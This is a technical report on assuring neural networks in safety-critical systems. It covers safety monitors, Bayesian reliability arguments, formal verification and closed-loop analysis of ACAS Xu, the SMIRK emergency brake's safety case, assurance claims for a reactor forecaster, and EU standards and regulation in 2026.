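Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network at successive stages of training. Each version drove 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor, a conventional system that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. They then replayed the runs and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. This showed which crashes the monitor would have prevented, without letting its earlier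 false alarms change the journey.

The table shows three of the versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Network version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. It had learned to handle more situations itself, but a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. Engineers who combined the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor's coverage of the second version would have underestimated the true crash rate by an average of 39% across four levels of traffic.

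The simulated car was far less safe than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues do not suggest that the same figures apply elsewhere. Their simulation also excluded accidents caused by the monitor, such as those from braking suddenly in front of another vehicle. They conclude only that the effect can happen and that developers can't assume in a safety argument that it is rare. Developers therefore have to test the network and monitor together after every retraining.

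This is a serious drawback for a system whose developers retrain it often. It is worst for monitors that catch only some errors, because their measured coverage depends on which errors the network makes. A guard that enforces a limit on the reactor's unreacted liquid is less affected. If its sensors and model are right, it blocks every feed rate that would exceed the limit, whichever network proposed it.

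### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it, such as how its developers designed and checked it. Bayesian inference combines this *prior* belief with the test results. It normally requires a complete distribution, with a probability for every possible PFD, but engineers can rarely justify so much detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the PFD is at most 0.001". It then finds the complete distribution that fits this belief and gives the least favourable result.

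Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give general formulas for such cases. Suppose engineers have a prior confidence a that the PFD is at most t, and want to claim that it is at most b, a less strict limit. The least favourable distribution puts a probability of a at exactly t and the rest just above b. After n demands without a failure, the confidence is at least:

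a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the reactor, let t be 0.001 and b be 0.005. With a prior confidence of 90%, the engineers need 187 failure-free demands to reach 95% confidence, compared with 598 in the classical test. With a prior confidence of 50%, they need 734. A weak prior belief therefore saves no testing, and even 50% may be hard to defend for a trained network.

A single failure can greatly reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor for an automated car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one scenario, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An analysis that distinguished the two types of failure then required about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence. An analysis that treated all failures alike required about a thousand times fewer. Under a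 weaker prior belief, which allowed for the possibility that one type of failure was practically impossible, no number of further correct decisions could restore the earlier confidence.

The simpler analysis also used the least favourable distribution, but its result was too optimistic because the data left out a relevant detail. If the reactor's log records only that the oracle was wrong, the engineers should repeat the calculation for every possible split between missed cooling failures and false alarms, and use the worst result.

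When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about whether successive tests were independent, failure-free results at first increased confidence but eventually reduced it, because a very long run of successes may mean only that conditions have stayed easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident contains no faults. In that case, further success never lowers confidence, although confidence levels off below 100%. This is another advantage of a simple trip over a network.

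Evidence from earlier conditions has limited value after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an automated car that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new environment. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its previous environment raises confidence that the car meets its target only from 84% to 90%, and further scenarios of that kind would add very little.

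### Bootstrapping from early operation

An aircraft maker cannot test for a billion hours before the first flight, but it can build confidence in stages, which is called *bootstrapping*. In Bloomfield and Rushby's illustration, the maker initially needs confidence in only about 100,000 hours of operation, because few aircraft fly in the first year. With strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support that confidence. The first year's safe operation then supports confidence in the next year, when more aircraft are flying, and so on.

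The reliability that can be claimed for a component after a period of failure-free operation depends mostly on how confident engineers were in it beforehand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to calculate the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with a set of prior beliefs. If a component has handled n demands without failure, and the engineers were 95% confident beforehand that it had no faults, the chance that it will handle another 10n without failure is at least 96%. But their prior belief alone implied a 95% chance that it would never fail. If they had been only 10% confident, the minimum would be about 16%.

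The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts bootstrapping supported by justified prior confidence, as theirs is. They also concede his point that early users face more risk than later ones, but argue that this is ethically acceptable if the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and experience then reduces it further.

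According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Peter Bishop and colleagues go further, arguing that some bootstrapping is inevitable because any claim of very high safety has a real chance of being wrong. They propose using conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage of deployment. Their proposal is a good reason to start with a small fleet, but it does not justify prior confidence in a neural network. If nobody can justify that confidence, the reply to Koopman fails, because the initial risk may not be tolerable.

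Conventional protection can make the initial risk at the reactor tolerable. The engineers could keep a trip with a PFD of 0.005 and run the oracle beside it without safety credit. The oracle would have to catch 59 cooling failures in a row to show that it misses no more than 5%. One reactor would take about 295 years to produce that many failures. Fifty similar reactors would take about six years, if their conditions were alike enough to combine the results.

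The network would also have to stay the same throughout. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement moves a model's behaviour away from what engineers tested. If developers retrained the oracle every year, each version would encounter only about ten real cooling failures. Even if a version detected all ten, the engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that it misses at most 26% of failures, unless they could show that evidence from earlier versions still applied.

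## Two neural-network systems and their safety evidence

Researchers have published detailed safety evidence for two neural-network systems, ACAS Xu and SMIRK. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks replace a table that already gives exact answers, so engineers can compare the networks with the table mathematically. SMIRK is an emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator and has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. As with the reactor forecaster, nobody can list the right answer for every input, so engineers have to estimate the error rate from samples.

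### The ACAS Xu table and its networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft, the *ownship*, how to turn when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes near. Once a second it gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3 degrees. The choice depends on seven inputs:

- the distance between the aircraft
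- the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers calculated a score for each advisory in advance and stored the scores in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 GB of memory, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. *ANITI DAYS 2023* (Pagetti, 2023) gives it as 4 GB. The networks that replace the table need about 3 MB.

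The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs and returns five scores, one per advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each has six hidden layers of 50 nodes and about 13,300 parameters. Together, the 45 networks have about 600,000 parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

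### What Reluplex proved about single answers

Reluplex is an algorithm for proving that a network's output meets a requirement for every input in a given range. Each hidden node in the ACAS Xu networks calculates a weighted sum and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Once it is known which case applies at every node, the network reduces to linear equations, but 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

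Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that has nothing to do with the Simplex architecture for fallbacks:

1. The engineers state a range of inputs and a required output.
2. Reluplex searches for an input in that range that violates the requirement.
3. During the search, it lets some nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairs them.
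4. If a node keeps needing repair, Reluplex considers its positive and negative cases separately.
5. If the search rules out every violating input, the requirement holds throughout the range.

Katz and colleagues often found that considering both cases for about 10% of the nodes settled the rest. They tested ten properties, each on 1 to 45 networks.

| Situation and required answer | Networks | Result |
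|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no result for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: "clear" is never the best option | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close ahead, flying away but more slowly than the ownship: "clear" is never the best option | 42 | Proved for all |
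| Four narrower cases, such as "strong right" for an intruder near on the left | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No result |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

They proved that the property held in 130 of 171 combinations of property and network, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. One proof took 50 hours for a single network.

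The violations had different causes. In the last row of the table, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The engineers had written that requirement too strictly. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections for rounding errors don't completely guarantee the results.

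A proved property may also contribute little to safety. The third row covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time, so even a correct advisory would come too late if both aircraft are at the same altitude.

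### Returning to the table where the networks may disagree

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, use the whole table as the requirement instead of choosing a few properties. Their hybrid design keeps the networks for most situations and part of the table for the rest:

1. They divide the range of inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
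2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. They check whether the network could give any other advisory inside the box. A fast, approximate tool settles the easy boxes, and Reluplex and a similar tool examine the others.
4. If a box fails the check, they store its position and the matching part of the table.
5. In flight, a conventional program checks whether the present situation is in a stored box. If it is, the table supplies the advisory. Otherwise the network does.

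As in Simplex switching, a trusted component takes over from the network, but here the decision to switch depends on a list that engineers prepare before the flight. A proof covers every situation in which the network remains in use, whereas the monitors for camera images could only estimate whether an input was unusual. The stored boxes took up less than 1 MB for all the networks that Damour and colleagues tested, so the design keeps most of the memory savings.

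They also trained and evaluated the networks on the entire table. The table contains the required answers, so the goal is to memorise it. Using the same data for both would normally be a serious mistake, because a network that memorises its training data usually performs worse on new cases, but here the proofs cover the gaps between the table's entries.

The demonstration covered only the case of two aircraft at the same altitude, with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. This required 304,000 boxes, whereas the full range of inputs would require about 37 billion. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, because the table gives similar advisories for slower aircraft. The approximate tool took about 15 minutes, and the exact tools took another two to three days.

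A network that agrees with the table also has the table's weaknesses. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) points out that the table accounts for only one intruder and divides continuous measurements into discrete steps. Work on the hybrid design has continued, and *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies assurance-case patterns to ACAS Xu in preparation for a new aviation standard.

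### How a series of reasonable answers can end in a collision

Each ACAS Xu advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. An *open-loop* analysis, such as Reluplex, examines one advisory at a time, while a *closed-loop* analysis follows the network and the aircraft together. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) presents a closed-loop analysis of the 45 networks.

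Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the ownship followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. Their method works backwards:

1. They round positions, speeds and headings, so that there are only finitely many situations to check.
2. They divide all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups.
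3. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and run the networks to see whether they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. They repeat this until no earlier situation is possible or the aircraft are more than 10 nautical miles apart, where an encounter begins.
5. If they reach such a starting point, they replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

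This usually produced a real collision in less than a minute. In one example, a fast intruder approached from behind while the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving away from its path. The published starting positions imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if neither had turned. But after seven seconds the network advised a weak right turn, and it kept repeating that advice. Over the next 54 seconds the ownship turned almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

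Any one of these advisories looks harmless, because a turn of 1.5 degrees is small and the intruder is miles away when the turn begins, but repeating the advisory creates the danger. None of the ten Reluplex properties covers any moment of this encounter, and a property about a single answer could not express the requirement that the aircraft stay apart for the next minute.

In another case the aircraft started on a collision course, with the ownship at about 120 km/h and the intruder at about 430 km/h. The network advised left turns, but near the end of the 159-second encounter it switched to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, and the input for the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.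 Engineers could avoid the jump by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle.

Backward analysis can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system avoids every collision under their assumptions. They found another collision at 964 feet per second, just below this range. The proof has limited practical value because it covers speeds of about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. It also applies only if the aircraft rounds the inputs in the same way before they reach the networks.

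Random simulation is a weak substitute for this kind of search. An earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran the same number under their own assumptions and found an average of 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude. They found only one collision in about 21 million encounters when the aircraft approached each other vertically. These rates come from evenly spread starting conditions, so they do not predict collision rates in real traffic.

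The original evaluation also compared the number of collisions with and without ACAS Xu. A system can do well on this measure while causing some new collisions, just as the reactor's adviser prevents some upsets and causes others. Bak and Tran analysed an early prototype. They did not run the original table through the same encounters, so their results don't show how many of the collisions came from replacing the table with networks.

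### SMIRK's task and data

SMIRK must brake for a pedestrian in its path and for nothing else. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its software, data and full safety case, which they built using the AMLAS method. SMIRK is only for use in a simulator, and they warn against putting it in a real vehicle.

They kept the operating domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. SMIRK makes each decision in steps:

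1. Radar detects an object and predicts a collision in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules rejects physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

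The hazard analysis identified missed pedestrians and *ghost braking*, or braking when no pedestrian is there. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but has almost no chance of counteracting sudden ghost braking. The requirements therefore include a strict limit on false detections.

The data requirements cover distances from 10 to 100 metres, all viewing angles, partly hidden pedestrians and a balance of age and gender. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 scenes with eight pedestrian figures and 100 scenes with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. They put each figure into only one data set. The developers trained the network on two men and a woman and tested it on another man and woman, and a separate team verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This is a stronger test than randomly dividing images of the same figures. But the simulator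 had no female construction workers or girls, so nobody could test the network on them.

### SMIRK's detector and its check

The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, a standard image network with about 7.5 million parameters. It draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. Borg and colleagues count a detection as correct if the area shared by this box and the true one is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A "false positive" can therefore be a real pedestrian whose box fits badly, in which case braking would be right.

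SMIRK checks for unusual inputs by applying an autoencoder to the part of the image around the detected object. If the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK treats the object as something other than a pedestrian and rejects it in all later images. The check is unreliable at close range, so the developers turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

The table shows the results on the verification images. The miss rate applies within 50 metres and the other figures within 80 metres.

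| Measure | Limit in the test | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False positives per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives, but adding the check brings it within the limit. Within 80 metres, false positives fall from 330 to 23. But the number of images with a missed pedestrian rises from 210 to 2,972. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The training data contained no construction workers, which is apparently why the check rejected him.

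The developers' own test had not revealed this. It used two pedestrian figures, and on those the check increased the misses only from 173 to 193. The verification set contained 158,066 images within 80 metres, but they showed only three figures, one of which exposed a serious weakness. An average over all the images doesn't show how badly the system might perform on a new kind of pedestrian.

Another problem with the last row of the table is that the test used a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement allows 1% of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, but the test allowed 3%. With the check switched on, 2.3% of the sequences failed, so SMIRK meets the test's limit but not the written requirement. An assessor should ask which limit follows from the hazard analysis.

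Averages also hide how often SMIRK misses pedestrians at the edge of the image, who are just entering or leaving the camera's view. With the check, it missed them in 22% of the verification images that showed them. These misses matter when someone steps into the road from the side.

Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, and repeated each with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape. In two of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before the impact. Both collisions counted as passes because SMIRK was only required to start braking. Even if the 50 pedestrian scenarios were independent and representative, braking in all of them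 would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of cases.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in a simulated scene unless they add it, so the network has been exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. All the simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature. A real road would also have animals, bags, road signs and shadows, and the safety case contains no evidence of how SMIRK would respond to them.

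### Specification, proof and guards compared

| | ACAS Xu | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers specified | An advisory for every entry in a table | Maximum error rates for a small operating domain |
| What researchers proved | Properties of single answers, agreement with the table at fixed speeds, and collision avoidance for a rounded version with a very fast ownship | Nothing about the networks |
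| What they only tested | Encounters with sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders, in simulation | The detector, the check and the complete brake, all in simulation |
| What the guard depends on | Part of the table, a list of boxes and correct measurements | A second network trained on the same three pedestrian figures |

The guards also differ in what happens after they reject an answer. The hybrid ACAS Xu uses the table's advisory instead, so an unnecessary rejection does little harm. SMIRK has no other source of answers. If its check wrongly rejects the detection of a real pedestrian, the car doesn't brake, and only the driver can prevent the collision. The check therefore reduces ghost braking but increases missed pedestrians.

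Engineers could make the reactor case resemble ACAS Xu by training a network to imitate a slow but trusted simulator. They could then try to prove that the network and simulator agree, and fall back on stored simulator results wherever they can't prove it. But the simulator might be wrong about blocked pipes, and they would still need a closed-loop analysis to show that the vessel stays below 140 °C when the feed follows the network's answers.

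### What current verification tools can handle

Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven tools worked on 25 sets of problems, which still include the ACAS Xu networks. The time limits for the problems in a set can total at most six hours, far less than the 50 hours that Reluplex once needed for a single property. A tool gains 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one.

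The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds for the values in each layer and divides the problem further where the bounds are too loose. It works on many types of network, including image networks and the transformers used in language models. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

The contest included problems based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 230 times as many as all the ACAS Xu networks combined and 18 times as many as SMIRK's detector. At least four tools entered this set of problems, though they did not necessarily prove every property in it. For still larger networks, one tool offers a method based on conformal prediction, but Kaulen and colleagues note that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

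The main obstacle to a proof for SMIRK's detector is therefore specifying what to prove, rather than the detector's size. Verification tools typically check whether an image network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular image may change slightly. A tool might prove this for an image of the construction worker, but the proof would not cover the next image, in which he has taken a step. The real requirement covers every image of a pedestrian on the road, and nobody can write that down as limits on pixel values.

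Bak and Tran's method only has to run a network, so it works for networks of any size. But it needs a small number of inputs that engineers can round. In their analysis, five rounded numbers describe an encounter. SMIRK's camera image has 360,960 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2³⁶⁰⁹⁶⁰ images to check.

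## Arguing the case, meeting the standards and keeping it valid

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It connects the failure calculations, proofs and test results to the assessor's decision. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

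Britain's nuclear industry justifies computer-based systems in two ways. Developers show they followed good practice throughout, and independent assessors examine whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Adelard warns that neural networks weaken both. Development methods change too quickly for good practice to settle, and assessors can do little with a trained network except test it from outside. Adelard therefore expects the argument to be mainly about the wider system, including how that system responds when the network is wrong.

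### Three claims that can justify an oracle

Adelard lists three high-level claims, and engineers can use different ones for different hazards. Whichever they choose, under British practice they are also expected to make the remaining risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means taking every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Engineers can claim that *failure of the AI is tolerable* because none of its possible outputs would cause a hazard. To support this claim, they need to know every output the component can produce and everything that equipment and people do with it. For example, a network that searches the reactor's old logs for patterns may have no connection to the feed valve, but the claim still fails if a technician reads the network's report, concludes that a trip sensor is healthy and skips a test. As with a fixed output limit, engineers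 also have to show that the AI is worth using.

Engineers can instead claim that *other components prevent the hazard*. They then need evidence that a guard, monitor or person detects the dangerous answers, that the fallback acts in time, and that no single cause will disable both the AI and its protection. This claim often fails because the AI and its protection share a sensor, the operator has too little time, or the detection rate was measured on an earlier version of the network.

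The remaining option is to claim that *the AI reduces larger risks than it adds*. The evidence has to compare the AI with the best alternative and include the consequences of its failures. Suppose a robot replaces a worker in a radioactive area but breaks down on one job in 20, and retrieving it exposes people to 30 times the dose of the original task. The average dose is 30/20, or 1.5, times the original. Adelard also doubts that a small improvement on some inputs can justify an AI that introduces new ways of failing. Using many small autonomous vehicles instead of one large one makes each crash less serious, but the benefit shrinks if one fault can stop or misdirect all of them.

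### The argument for the reactor forecaster

Suppose the reactor's engineers use the forecaster to choose feed rates and claim no credit for the upsets it averts. They assume that bad advice causes 0.1 upsets a year, roughly the lowest rate IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control loop. Demands on the trip rise from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, so the trip needs a PFD of 0.0033 instead of 0.005. The vessel would then rupture 0.3 × 0.0033 × 0.01 = 0.0000099 times a year, just within the target of 0.00001. Six claims support this result.

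| Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The oracle can affect the vessel only through the feed rate | Wiring diagrams and an analysis of commands and feedback | Operators start using the forecasts to decide when to service the cooling pump |
| 2. The guard keeps the unreacted fraction below about 0.27 and misses at most one dangerous recommendation in 500 | A proof of its program, sensor calibration and measurements of the reaction's heat | A new supplier's liquid releases more heat |
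| 3. Bad advice causes at most 0.1 trip demands a year | The number of dangerous recommendations in a trial, and the guard's miss rate | Retraining makes dangerous recommendations more common |
| 4. The trip has a PFD of at most 0.0033 and shares no equipment with the oracle or guard | Development to SIL 2, failure records and regular valve tests | One faulty instrument calibrates every temperature sensor |
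| 5. A conventional controller can take over the feed at any time | Tests with missing, late and frozen forecasts | The controller's settings are out of date because nobody uses it |
| 6. The plant detects changes that invalidate the other claims and withdraws the oracle in time | Performance indicators, change records and drills | Nobody has the authority to stop using the oracle |

The claims also depend on each other. If a manager later raised the guard's limit from 0.27 to 0.4 to speed up production, a new proof could show that the guard enforces the new limit, but the trip alone would no longer keep the vessel within 140 °C. Whoever changes one claim therefore has to check the others.

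An assessor could also object that the plant would be safer with the better trip and no oracle, since the rupture frequency would be 0.2 × 0.0033 × 0.01 = 0.0000066 a year. The engineers might reply that the oracle averts 80% of the original upsets, so total demand would be 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14 a year and the rupture frequency about 0.0000046. They would then be claiming that the AI reduces more risk than it adds, and would need separate evidence for this, such as a comparison of similar reactors with and without the oracle.

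### Questions for an assessor

The IET groups its advice on assurance cases under ten "pillars", which include data, security, human factors and maintenance as well as hazard analysis and testing. It recommends examining how the pillars interact. The questions below follow the same principle.

| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| What happens if the oracle gives the most harmful answer possible? | "It has never done that in testing" |
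| How much risk reduction does the argument claim for it? | An accuracy percentage instead of a PFD or demand rate |
| Who decides whether an answer was right? | No written rule for cases where experts disagree |
| How many independent dangerous events did the tests include? | A large number of images or minutes taken from a few events |
| Where does each test limit come from? | A limit looser than the written requirement, as in SMIRK's safety case |
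| What do the oracle and its protection share? | A diagram that leaves out power supplies and maintenance |
| How long does the fallback take from the worst permitted state? | An average time, or a time that starts with the alarm instead of the failure |
| How often do people reject wrong advice? | "A trained operator reviews everything" |
| Who supplied the original model and its training data? | A supplier's name and a benchmark score |
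| Who could alter the sensor readings or the network's weights? | "The plant network is isolated", with no list of the ways updates get in |
| Could investigators reconstruct a wrong answer? | Records of the outputs without the inputs or software version |
| What would make the plant stop using the oracle? | "We would review the situation" |

The question about the supplier matters because developers often start from a model that another company has trained. Adelard warns that the history of such a model's code or data may be unknown, and that the model may contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave in specific circumstances.

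Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, illustrate why records matter with a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake does not engage. Without a record, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

### Voluntary standards in December 2026

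ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, was still a draft in October 2026. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so it will supplement IEC 61508. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains the worked examples that were open for comment until April. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

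The third edition of IEC 61508 is due in early 2027. On 1 June 2026, IEC registered the final text of its Part 3, which covers software, for formal approval. According to IEC's summary of the changes, the new Part 3 adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken anything, and an annex on "data driven systems". This annex may not cover neural networks, because in the current edition the term refers to conventional software adapted to an application through configuration data.

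For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 is available now. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered a project for Part 2 of a full ISO 8800 series. This part will set general requirements and a safety life cycle for any kind of AI, and later parts can add detail for machine learning.

The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have been developing ARP6983/ED-324, a process for certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Its planned first version covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. An aircraft developer should agree with EASA on which version of each document applies, because both affect how much evidence the developer must collect while training the model.

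### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules for safety components do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed high-risk uses, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment.

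The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The reactor's oracle would clearly qualify if it served as a second channel that stops the feed. If it instead advised on feed rates, its developers might call it a performance optimiser, but the hazard analysis would still have to show whether bad advice could contribute to a rupture.

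The route also depends on the equipment. The AI Act's high-risk rules still apply directly to products such as pressure vessels. Machines such as presses and industrial robots now come mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. That regulation requires third-party assessment of machine-learning safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour. A component that keeps learning in service fits this description, but a network with fixed weights may not, so manufacturers should settle the question with an assessment body early.

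The European Commission must add the AI Act's relevant high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' AI safeguards unsettled for two years, and that voluntary standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. However, EUROGIP notes that the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Manufacturers therefore can't ignore a dangerous brake that uses AI in the meantime, but detailed AI requirements, such as those for record-keeping, will apply only later.

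Manufacturers also lack *harmonised standards*, which give a legal presumption of compliance, for most of the AI Act's requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one has appeared, on quality management. IEC 61508 does not provide this presumption because no EU directive recognises it as a harmonised standard, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

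Aircraft still have their own certification system. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules for AI safety components.

| Document | Binding? | What it would require of an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| TS 22440, draft | No | Suitable AI properties, methods and architecture, in addition to existing functional safety requirements |
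| IEC 61508, second edition | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | A trip and guard built to their SIL, and a justification for any network in the safety function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and the planned ISO 8800 series | No | Limits on AI errors that follow from the risk to the whole vehicle |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | No, though an authority may accept it as a way to comply | A controlled process for data, training and verification |
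| EASA's proposed specifications | Not as a proposal | Evidence that the AI is trustworthy in its intended aviation use |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Third-party assessment if it is a self-evolving safety component, with further AI requirements by August 2028 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security |

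The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI systems already on the market when the rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The exemption could give a plant's owner a reason not to retrain an oracle whose forecasts are getting worse. But it affects only the owner's duties under the AI Act, and the safety argument still fails if the oracle no longer performs as claimed.

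### Why retraining requires new evidence

Correcting a wrong constant in the trip's program may affect only one function. An engineer can identify the other functions that use it, repeat their tests and run a regression test on the whole program.

Retraining the forecaster on more blocked pipes, by contrast, can also change its forecasts for pump failures and normal production. Adelard adds that nobody can feasibly predict these changes. Engineers therefore have to repeat all the network's tests, and repeat the hazard analysis if the tests reveal a new kind of error.

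If the developers used the old test cases to decide how to retrain the network, the new version also needs new test cases. The limit of 8 misses in 100 requires another 36 independent cooling failures. The engineers also have to count the new version's dangerous recommendations.

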